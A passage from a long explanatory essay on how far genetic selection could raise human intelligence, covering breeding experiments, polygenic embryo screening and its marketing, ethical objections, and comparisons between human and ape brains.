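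Intelligence presumably depends on many such properties, so bringing all of them to their best levels might still help a great deal. But the best genome would then contain only some of the variants researchers now count as favourable. A GWAS that estimates one average effect for each variant can't show at what point adding more of them would stop helping.

Myers asks why evolution has not already produced such brains, since people 100,000 years ago seem to have been about as capable as we are. One answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. Alexander gives the example of a larger head, which might have added 20 IQ points but made childbirth more dangerous. That could have been a bad trade for hunter-gatherers but a good one today, when doctors can perform caesareans. Larger brains also need more food, which was often scarce. So the present average need not be close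 to the best that human DNA could achieve, but some favourable variants may have drawbacks we haven't noticed.

### How much follows from the calculation

A person would need only a small part of the possible gain to be somewhat more intelligent than the most able people known. In the model where the average person has 1,000 harmful variants of equal effect and heritability is 0.5, the best guess is that genes accounted for half of von Neumann's advantage if he was at +6 SD. He would then have had about 127 fewer harmful variants than average, but would still have carried about 870.

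Someone with von Neumann's upbringing and luck but 85 fewer harmful variants would be at +8 SD. Their genetic advantage would be 7.1 SDs, compared with about 6.3 for the genetically luckiest of the eight billion people now alive. This is only slightly outside the existing range, so the variants' effects have to keep adding up only slightly further than they already seem to. With the downward bend used earlier, the gain over von Neumann would still be 1.8 SD, instead of 2. We think this conclusion is very likely true, although nobody yet knows which 85 variants to change.

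People could reach +24 or +71 SD only if effects kept adding up far beyond anything observed, side effects stayed manageable, and few of the relevant properties were already near their optimum. Alexander points out that costs may also grow faster than gains. If ten genes protect the heart and each has a version that raises intelligence instead, switching one may be harmless, but switching all ten could be fatal. The existence of people with an IQ of 150 is therefore weak evidence that an IQ of 300 is possible. The brain's size and energy supply would also limit intelligence at some point.

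Hsu accepts that IQ may be meaningless at 1,000, but is confident that such a person would far surpass all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The ablest of 100 billion people would be only about 6.7 SD above the mean, so Hsu could be right about this even if the real gain were a small fraction of the calculated one. But the claim that the human range is narrow depends on the size of the gain. If existing variants could add only another 2 SD at the top, people would already cover most of the range that human DNA allows.

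## Selection in plants, animals and human embryos

For more than a century, breeders have tested how far selection can change a trait that depends on many genetic variants. Their experiments are the closest we have to a practical test of Hsu's calculation, although nobody has bred an animal for general reasoning. Companies now offer parents a weak form of this selection, ranking embryos from fertility treatment by predicted intelligence.

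### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, R is how far their offspring will exceed that same average, and h² is the heritability, counting only additive effects. Suppose a flock of chickens averages 2,000 grams and a farmer breeds only from birds that average 2,400 grams, so S is 400. If heritability is 0.4, the next generation will average 2,000 + 0.4 × 400 = 2,160 grams. The other 240 grams of the parents' advantage came from things they don't pass on, such as a good place at the feeder.

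The same arithmetic applies to people. If a group of couples all had IQs of 130 and heritability were 0.5, their children would average about 115 in ordinary surroundings. The children would probably score higher, because their parents also provide the home they grow up in.

A farmer who repeats the procedure starts the second round from 2,160 grams, so the gains accumulate. The gains shrink if selection uses up the variation, which happens quickly when only a few genetic variants affect the trait and slowly when thousands do. The equation is reliable for only a generation or so, and breeders have to keep measuring their animals to know whether it still holds.

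### Maize and chickens

The longest experiment of this kind began in 1896, when the chemist Cyril Hopkins analysed the kernels from 163 ears of maize at the University of Illinois. Hopkins planted seed from the ears richest in oil in one plot and from the poorest in another, and did the same for protein. Researchers have continued the selection for more than 100 generations, one a year. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results:

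| | Starting population | Selected for more | Selected for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |

Hsu treats the 32 SDs between the two oil lines as a precedent for human ability, but the rise in the high line is more relevant. If 19 percentage points equal 32 SDs, one SD is about 0.6 points, so the high line has risen about 25 SDs and the low line has fallen about 7. The rise is still enormous, though it averaged only a quarter of an SD a year. No plant in Hopkins's original field can have had close to 20% oil.

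*Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the end of progress in the low lines to measurement problems in the low-oil line, where oil content can't fall below zero, and to physiological problems in the low-protein line. A shortage of variants had little to do with it. When researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, both low lines responded rapidly, so plenty of useful variation remained. Geneticists who later crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines found at least 50 regions of DNA behind the difference, none of which accounted for more than 2% of it, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. Some of the variants probably arose by mutation during the experiment, so the maize result is not a pure test of what the variants present at the start could do, which is the subject of Hsu's calculation.

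Farm animals have changed almost as much. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, lay perhaps 10 to 15 eggs a year, while a commercial hen lays more than 300. Better feed and artificial light account for part of the difference. To isolate the genetic part in meat chickens, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a strain unchanged since 1957 alongside a commercial strain from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the old birds weighed 0.9 kilograms and the modern ones 4.2. Crops have also improved steadily. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that when researchers grew American maize varieties from a 70-year period side by side, yields were about 1% higher for each later year of release.

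Breeding for higher production has harmed these animals. A hen takes calcium from her bones to make eggshell, and a Danish survey of about 4,800 laying hens found broken breastbones in at least half the birds in every flock. Fast-growing meat chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration the feed of those kept for breeding, which otherwise grow too fat to reproduce well. Dairy cows became less fertile over several decades while breeders selected mainly for milk. Fertility stabilised once breeders included it in the index they used to rank bulls, so some of the decline came from ignoring fertility rather than from an unavoidable conflict between fertility and milk yield.

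Selection also favours any trait that raises the measured number, whether or not the breeder intended it. The geneticist William Muir kept hens in shared cages, where they tend to peck one another to death, and bred from the best cages instead of the best individuals. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 9% and annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen. Much of the gain came from hens no longer killing one another.

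### Animals selected for learning and brain size

In the late 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began running rats through a maze with 17 choice points and counting their wrong turns. He bred the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. After seven generations, the error counts of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats hardly overlapped. Further selection widened the gap very little.

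In 1949 L. V. Searle tested Tryon's bright and dull rats on a range of tasks other than the maze used to select them. The bright rats did no better than the dull ones on several tasks and worse on some. The strains also differed in temperament: the bright rats worked harder for food, while the dull ones seemed frightened of parts of the apparatus. Performance in Tryon's maze depended partly on hunger and fear, so selecting for it had not simply produced clever rats and stupid ones.

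Nor was the advantage in such strains fixed. R. M. Cooper and J. P. Zubek (1958) used another pair of bright and dull strains, bred at McGill University, and raised young rats in different conditions before testing them:

| Upbringing | Errors, bright strain | Errors, dull strain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cages | 170 | 170 |
| Ordinary laboratory cages | 117 | 164 |
| Cages with ramps, tunnels and toys | 111 | 120 |

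Breeders had selected these rats in ordinary cages, and the genetic difference mattered much only in those conditions. The groups were small, and the test may have been too easy to separate the best rats. Even so, a geneticist who estimated the effects of variants from the middle row would have predicted the results in the other two rows badly.

Selecting for brain size avoids the problem of selecting on a narrow task. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies, weighed the parents' brains afterwards, and continued with the offspring of those whose brains were largest or smallest for their bodies. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines. Large-brained females, but not males, were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to find food. Drawbacks appeared just as quickly. In the large-brained lines, guts were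 20% smaller in males and 8% smaller in females, and the fish had 19% fewer offspring.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that one sex's improvement on a single test showed better cognition in general. In later experiments by Kotrschal's group, large-brained males learned a maze faster and large-brained females survived longer among predators, which strengthens the case. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki had found a similar trade-off in fruit flies. Within about 15 generations of selection, their flies became better at learning which food to avoid, but the larvae competed poorly when food was short.

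### How far these results carry over to human reasoning

The maize experiment shows that a trait can go well beyond the range already seen in a population when thousands of variants each have a small effect on it, which refutes one possible objection to Hsu. But reasoning may not be like oil content. A kernel with more oil mostly needs a larger germ and more of the same chemistry, whereas reasoning depends on many parts of the brain working together, and more of one may be useless or harmful without more of another.

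Racehorses may be a better comparison, since speed depends on the heart, lungs, muscles and bones together. Breeders have selected thoroughbreds intensively for centuries. Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson analysed more than 600,000 British race times in 2015 and found that horses were still getting faster in sprints, but that the best horses over middle and long distances seemed to be approaching a plateau. No thoroughbred runs close to four times as fast as its ancestors, though air resistance, ground and muscle set physical limits on speed that may have no equivalent in thinking.

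Some costs of selection also carry over to people less than others do. A small gut puts a guppy at a disadvantage in a stream but perhaps not in a tank with regular meals, and people in rich countries also tend to have reliable food. Harm to fertility or mental health would be harder to offset with more food.

Human selection risks repeating Tryon's mistake, because the largest genetic studies rely on a test that takes a few minutes. However, the polygenic score predicts more than performance on one test. Herasight's researchers found that a sibling with a score one SD higher also had 0.15 SD more education and 0.10 SD more family income, but they found no clear difference in happiness. In American children, most of the score's associations with 20 psychological traits were favourable, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, although these comparisons were between families,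 not within them.

### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that fertility clinics have tested embryos for missing chromosomes and single-gene diseases for more than two decades. Scoring embryos for complex traits is newer. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a company reads the DNA and calculates polygenic scores. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without altering its DNA.

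Four quantities determine the expected gain in IQ points:

gain = 15 × δ × √½ × Eₙ

The 15 converts SDs into IQ points. The direct effect, δ, is the number of SDs by which ability rises for each SD of the polygenic score, after removing the effects of family background and ancestry. The √½ reflects the fact that the scores of embryos from the same parents have half the variance of scores in the whole population, if parents pair at random. Eₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve, in SDs. The best of five draws is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54.

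With the direct effect of about 0.45 that Herasight's researchers estimated, five embryos give 15 × 0.45 × 0.71 × 1.16, or about 5.5 points. The table also shows the gain with the adult figure of 0.15 from Lin and colleagues' British twins, and with a perfect score for a trait whose additive heritability is 0.5:

| Embryos | Best draw, in SDs | Gain if δ = 0.15 | Gain if δ = 0.45 | Gain with a perfect score (δ = 0.71) |
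|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds less than going from one to ten, so improving the score helps more than adding embryos. The lower figure of 0.15 comes from an older score and is not corrected for unreliable tests, so it is probably too low for the best current scores.

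The first thorough analysis, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available, which corresponds to a direct effect of about 0.2. It also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

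In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev calculated the most that selection on common variants could achieve. He simulated 100,000 families, using Howe and colleagues' within-family heritability of 14% for cognitive ability, and found a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. For comparison, he notes that a person's score typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test within a month. But the 14% figure is the heritability of scores on imperfect tests. If those tests were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the heritability of the underlying ability would be about 23% and the maximum gain from ten embryos would be nearly 8 points, so a company that promises 7 is claiming to be close to that limit.

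Gusev raises another concern, which calculation alone can't resolve. In UK Biobank, variants that seem to raise a child's cognitive ability directly tend to go with lower ability when the parents carry them but don't pass them on. The correlation between the two kinds of effect was −0.59, and in simulations the selective recruitment of volunteers explained less than half of it. Gusev suspects that something in the data is still distorting the estimates and doubts that the variants really have opposite effects.

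These figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but often it doesn't, and the parents try the next one. If each of five embryos has a 50% chance of producing a child, the expected gain with δ at 0.45 falls from 5.6 points to about 3. For comparison, *Non-invasive prenatal testing for ‘non-medical’ traits* describes a small deletion on chromosome 15 that lowers IQ by 4.3 points on average, an effect that doctors would consider too slight to be a medical condition.

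### Company claims and the advertising watchdog

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, put up subway advertisements in late 2025 with the slogans "Have Your Best Baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic". In September 2026 it announced a new set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote that the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

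The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who choose the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one should expect to gain half of that. Freedom Bunker reports the company's own figures as about 7 points for ten embryos and 5 for five. By the formula, a gap of 14.3 points implies a direct effect of 0.44, and the square of that, 0.19, matches the company's statement that the score explains about 19% of the variance. The competitors Nucleus and Herasight therefore claim almost the same accuracy. But both tested their scores on UK Biobank siblings and corrected for the same unreliable test, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent samples would be.

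A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, had ruled that the company's earlier marketing overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that the division found the company had not shown it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ from several. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the division reasoned that an average benefit across large groups doesn't show that a test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

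The watchdog was right even if the company's numbers are correct. Suppose the direct effect is 0.45 and siblings' underlying abilities correlate at 0.5. Of two embryos, the one with the higher score would then be the more able about 65% of the time. Of five, the top-scoring embryo would be the most able just under 40% of the time, compared with 20% if the parents chose at random. The average gain could therefore be five points even if most families choosing among five embryos failed to pick the most able one.

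In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls polygenic embryo screening unproven even for disease and would allow it only in supervised research. It considers selection for traits such as intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The society points out that the scores are based mostly on data from adults of European descent who grew up decades ago, and that nobody can check the predictions for today's embryos until the children are grown.

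No one has tested a cohort of children whose parents selected them for intelligence. The first baby known to have come from polygenic screening was born in 2020, and her parents had screened for disease. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data on polygenic screening come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. Comparisons of adult siblings are a good substitute in one respect, because siblings inherit their parents' variants by chance, just as embryos do. But these comparisons can't reveal errors in reading DNA from a few cells, or show how the variants will affect people in the 2040s, when embryos selected now will be adults.

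A direct test would not need to be large. If clinics implanted either the top-scoring embryo or a randomly chosen one, about 140 children in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take about 560 in each. But the results would take ten years or more, and it would be hard to persuade parents who have paid for a ranking to accept a random choice.

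### Repeated selection and gene editing

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a table of possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed a score that captures all the additive variance, so their figures for a single round with 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos are those in the last column above. They presented these as maximum gains, not forecasts for any existing test.

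Their larger figures came from repeating the procedure in the laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make the next generation of embryos. A generation might then take months instead of 25 years or more, and nobody would be born until the last generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would gain less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten, with diminishing returns. With a direct effect of 0.45 instead of 0.71, ten rounds would give at most 73 points.

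Biologists can't yet do this with human cells. In 2016 a Japanese team produced healthy mice from eggs grown entirely in a dish. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got some of the eggs to shed half their chromosomes, as an egg must, but the resulting embryos had chromosomal abnormalities. Cells in culture also pick up mutations and chemical errors, which would have time to accumulate over ten rounds.

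Ten generations of embryos selected in a dish would also provide no measurements of intelligence. The maize experiment worked because researchers measured the oil in every generation, and dairy breeders who choose bulls by polygenic score keep updating the score with milk records from the bulls' daughters. Without such updates, the score for embryos would become less accurate with each round as the shuffling of DNA separated markers from the variants they track. Each round would also select for any errors in the original estimates. We therefore expect the real gain to fall well short of 73 points, but nobody can say by how much.

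Gene editing could in principle go further, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry, but it would require many edits. If a variant is worth 0.2 points per copy and half of all copies are unfavourable, correcting 100 such places in an average embryo would add 20 points. But geneticists usually know only which stretch of DNA matters, and not which letter within it. If they chose the right letter one time in five, the gain would be 4 points, which is less than choosing among five embryos would give. If each edit also had a 1% chance of a harmful mistake, only 37% of embryos would come through 100 edits unharmed.

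The only well-known attempt to produce edited babies aimed to make them resistant to HIV, not to raise their intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The edits did not reproduce the protective variant he was aiming for and probably did not reach every cell. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Most countries with laws on the subject forbid implanting edited embryos.

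Choosing among embryos may now raise a child's expected IQ by a few points. At 7 points a generation, choosing the best of ten embryos would take eight or nine generations to raise an average family line by 60 points, even if the gains never diminished. The gains that would matter for Hsu's argument have only been calculated, not observed.

### Ethical objections and replies

The simplest objection is that companies are selling something that buyers can't check. One woman told CBS News (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*) that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000, though she wanted a healthy child, not a clever one. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told the broadcaster that "the science just isn't there". Sadeghi replies that the company offers predictions, not guarantees, and that parents should have as much information as possible. If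 a couple is going through IVF anyway and has several healthy embryos, a weak prediction does little direct harm. It could do more if they had extra rounds of treatment because of it, or discarded embryos they might later need.

Others would object even to an accurate test. Tabery points out that someone slightly below average in intelligence can live perfectly well. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, however, argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child expected to have the best life, and Sadeghi compares selecting embryos with choosing a tall or well-educated partner. But people rarely choose a partner by ranking candidates on a predicted test score, and a child selected this way may grow up knowing the rank. ASRM worries that parents would steer the child's upbringing to fit the prediction. Defenders answer that general ability widens a child's options, and that the selected child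 can hardly complain about the selection, because the alternative was not to exist.

Embryo selection could also widen existing inequalities, because the tests are expensive, insurers don't cover them, and the scores work best for people of European descent. Public funding would make the tests affordable, but the scores would still work less well for other populations. Disability advocates fear that widespread selection would make society less willing to support people whose parents did not select. Supporters distinguish private choice from the compulsory eugenics of the twentieth century, when governments sterilised people against their will. That distinction is very important, but it would become less clear if schools, insurers or relatives began to expect parents to use the tests.

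## Comparisons between species and the limits of brains

Breeders mostly work with the variants a species already has. Over millions of years, evolution has also produced new variants and new genes, and some of these separate people from the other apes. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025).

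### One letter in a hundred

Hsu notes that a person and a chimpanzee differ at about one DNA letter in 100, ten times the difference between two people. He finds it interesting that relatively few genetic changes can make such a difference to cognitive ability.

The percentage difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes depends on how researchers count. The original chimpanzee genome paper, from 2005, put it at 1.23%. *MUMmer4*, which describes newer software for comparing genomes, puts it at 1.93%, partly because the comparison covered 16% more DNA. Both figures leave out DNA that doesn't line up. Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another's, depending on the species.

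Even if researchers agreed on a percentage, we could infer little about ability from it. One per cent of three billion letters is 30 million differences. Most of them probably do nothing, but a single changed letter in some genes can cause severe disability. Chimpanzees and bonobos differ at about 0.42% of letters outside the sex chromosomes, according to *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution*. That is four times the difference between two people, yet the two species do about equally well on most cognitive tests.

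Growth can also magnify a small genetic change. The cells that produce the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, first multiply by dividing in two. One extra round of division would double their number, which could increase the cortex from 8 billion neurons (nerve cells), roughly as many as a chimpanzee has, to 16 billion, roughly as many as a person has. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may explain part of the human brain's size by prolonging growth before birth.

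The comparison also does not directly support Hsu's sum, because Hsu adds up variants that differ between people, and nearly everyone shares the DNA that separates us from chimpanzees.

### Brains and test results compared

| | Humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,300 cm³ | about 400 cm³ |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion (predicted) |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | about 8 billion |
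| Energy used by the brain | 516 kcal a day | about 170 kcal a day |
| Physical tasks solved (children aged 2½) | 68% | 68% |
| Social tasks solved (children aged 2½) | 74% | about 35% |

In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with no unusual design. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as large, but a rodent brain 35 times as large. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would therefore have about 12 billion neurons. Elephant brains are much heavier than human brains, but *The elephant brain in numbers* reports only 5.6 billion neurons in an elephant's cortex.

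Neuron counts can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person. They used a different counting method, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

The test results in the table come from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a working tool, and the social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a pointing gesture. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social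 ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply "more cerebral horsepower".

A two-year-old's brain is already about 80% of adult size, so the children had over twice the brain volume of the chimpanzees, yet they did no better on the physical tasks. But the children's brains were immature, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would have done far better. The social tasks also favoured the children, because a human gave the cues. The study is good evidence that social learning develops early in people, but weaker evidence that adult humans lack a general advantage in reasoning.

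### Two human genes that enlarge the brain

Geneticists have found a few genes that work only in humans and affect brain growth. The best-known group is *NOTCH2NL*, a set of partial copies of an older gene. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the working human copies emerged 2.2 to 3.7 million years ago. Other apes have similar copies, but these lack a deletion of four DNA letters that seems necessary for making a stable protein.

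The *NOTCH2NL* protein keeps the cells that produce neurons dividing longer before they become neurons themselves. When researchers deleted *NOTCH2NL* from human brain organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish), the organoids were smaller and their cells matured too early, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*. People with a missing stretch of DNA around these genes tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy tend to have large ones. The stretch contains other genes too, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be the only cause.

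Real and colleagues found that one of the three working copies of *NOTCH2NL* was present in all 70 human sequences they examined, while the others were sometimes missing or overwritten. Genome-wide association studies often leave out this region because the copies are hard to tell apart. If differences between people in these copies affect intelligence, those studies could have missed the effect.

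Researchers have also added a second gene, *ARHGAP11B*, to marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that mice with the gene also had a larger cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests. The marmoset experiment ended before birth, so nobody knows whether a monkey with the gene would be more intelligent.

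These genes probably contributed to the human brain, but brains can grow larger without them. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* points out that a macaque's cortex has about 1.7 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 8 billion. These genes can't explain that nearly fivefold difference, which is larger than the twofold difference between chimpanzees and humans.

### Individual brains, language and culture

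Chimpanzees live in parts of Africa, while people have settled nearly everywhere and visited the Moon. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this contrast to argue that modest changes to a brain can bring enormous gains. But much of human success comes from knowledge that no individual could work out alone.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, but probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. Their brains were no worse than those of the Yandruwandha, or of the engineers who later built spacecraft. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

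Culture can't be the whole cause either, because apes raised among humans don't acquire it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. Later researchers taught apes hundreds of signs or symbols, but very little grammar.

Culture seems to explain most of what people have achieved, and differences in the brain explain why only people could accumulate so much culture. This weakens the argument from species comparisons that minds far beyond ours are possible. If the decisive change was a single step to language, another increase in brainpower of the same size might not bring a similar gain. But a mind that learned faster or remembered more could make much better use of the culture that already exists.

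### Brain size and test scores among people

Among people, brain size correlates only modestly with test scores. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The analyses they considered gave estimates from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective reporting had probably raised the average somewhat. In 18,426 UK Biobank participants, the correlation was 0.28.

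A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variance. Some of the correlation could arise even if brain size had no effect on ability. For example, if intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their children would inherit variants for both. But within a family, the sibling with the larger brain would not tend to be more able, because siblings inherit the two sets of variants separately. Lee and Morris describe a study that found clear correlations within families, using both brain scans and head circumference. A shared cause, such as an illness that affected one sibling, could still explain part of those correlations.

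The correlation among people also extrapolates badly to other species. Brain volume has an SD of roughly 120 cm³, so a chimpanzee's brain is about 7.5 SDs smaller than ours. Each SD goes with 15 × 0.24 = 3.6 IQ points, so a straight line would give the chimpanzee an IQ of 73. Many people with that score can read and hold a job, which chimpanzees can't do. Either the relationship isn't linear over that range, or other differences between the two brains matter more than size. Deary and colleagues point out that men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence.

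### Ancient DNA and recent selection

Human evolution did not stop when our brains reached their present size. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, together with 6,438 modern ones. They used polygenic scores from present-day studies and asked how far the average had moved over 10,000 years:

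| Variants that today go with | Change in the average score, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Higher household income | +1.12 |
| Higher intelligence test scores | +0.74 |
| More years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |

Most of the increase in the first three rows happened before about 2,000 years ago. The team found no trend in variants for brain volume.

Migration can look like selection. If newcomers with different variants replace part of a population, its average score changes even if nobody has more children because of those variants. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* associates the height difference between northern and southern Europe with ancestry from the steppe, not with selection. To account for migration, Akbari and colleagues tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict their variants beyond what their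 relatedness to everyone else in the data predicted. The score for height showed an overwhelmingly significant trend that disappeared with this correction.

They made two further checks on schooling, for which the data are best. Variants identified in East Asian studies showed the same trend in the ancient West Eurasians, which is hard to explain by migration within Europe. Estimates from family studies also showed the trend, but only weakly. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, though many of the same people may be in both studies.

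We think selection probably did act on these variants, but it is much less clear that it favoured intelligence. For most of this period, nobody took tests or went to school. The variants also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on body fat or something else. If we use the direct effects from the sibling studies described earlier (0.15 to 0.45), a change of 0.74 SD would amount to about 2 to 5 IQ points today. Variants missing from the score may have changed in frequency too.

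The change was also very slow, at about 0.002 SD per generation. The Illinois maize breeders raised oil content more than a hundred times faster.

### Why evolution did not make people more intelligent

Brains need a lot of energy, which may answer Myers's question of why evolution hasn't already made people more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel calculates that every billion neurons need about 6 kcal a day, so a human brain uses about a quarter of the body's energy. The 60 billion neurons that our ancestors added to an orangutan-sized brain need 360 kcal a day, which would be hard to get from raw wild food. She thinks cooking made this possible, because cooked food takes less time to eat and gives more energy. Today, a brain with 10% more neurons would need only 52 extra kcal a day, about as much as half a banana provides.

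Childbirth is another possible limit, because a baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. A brain 10% larger in volume would make the head about 3% wider, but even a few extra millimetres could be dangerous without surgery. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's energy supply limits the length of pregnancy more than her pelvis does. Much of the brain's growth also happens after birth, so a larger adult brain need not mean a much larger newborn head.

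Large brains also take a long time to develop. At around age five, a child's brain uses over 40% of the body's energy, and the body grows unusually slowly. A longer childhood means more years in which a child can die before reproducing, and more years of work for the parents.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher intelligence brings a greater risk of mental illness, as some people suspect. Genetic variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be linked to more autism but less schizophrenia. In the ancient DNA, variants linked to psychosis became rarer while those linked to test scores became more common. Other drawbacks may be harder to see, like the smaller guts of the large-brained guppies.

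Greater intelligence may also have increased a person's number of descendants less than we would expect. If someone invents a better fish trap, the neighbours can copy it, so their children benefit almost as much as the inventor's.

Finally, evolution may not have had enough time. Suppose that people one SD above average in ability had 5% more surviving children. A variant that added 0.2 IQ points would increase the number of surviving children by only 0.07%. The variant would take about 6,600 generations, or 190,000 years, to go from a frequency of 10% to 90%, even if conditions never changed and chance played no part.

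### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turn this question into a test for proposed enhancements. They compare a human body to a very complicated machine built by a master engineer. Someone who tinkers with it should first ask why the engineer didn't make the same improvement. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and give three kinds of answer that would make an enhancement more plausible:

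- **Conditions have changed.** The costs of feeding a larger brain and giving birth to a larger head have fallen, and reading and mathematics have made some abilities more valuable.
- **We want something different from what evolution favours.** Contraception, for example, is useful to people precisely because it leaves them with fewer descendants.
- **Evolution could not get there.** It can't make a change that requires several steps if the first step is harmful. It also works slowly, and some materials and designs are out of its reach.

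If none of these answers applies, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. For example, if a drug improved concentration by raising the level of one brain chemical, we would need a good explanation of why evolution hadn't already raised it, since it could easily have done so. The drug might still be worth taking if constant concentration was dangerous among predators but is useful in an office.

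Replacing many slightly harmful variants passes the test more easily, because selection could hardly remove variants with such small effects. But this argument works best for variants that have always been slightly harmful. If a variant is common because it protects against infection, for instance, it may still be useful. The test also can't measure how much someone would gain from the replacements, and Hsu's larger figures depend on that.

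### Physical limits on larger and faster brains

Even with unlimited food and no birth canal, a brain can't grow indefinitely without losing speed or connections. Long-distance connections run through the white matter, which consists of axons, the thin fibres that carry signals between neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues measured how these connections change as a primate's cortex gains neurons. With ten times as many neurons:

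- the number of neurons with long-distance axons rises only about 7-fold
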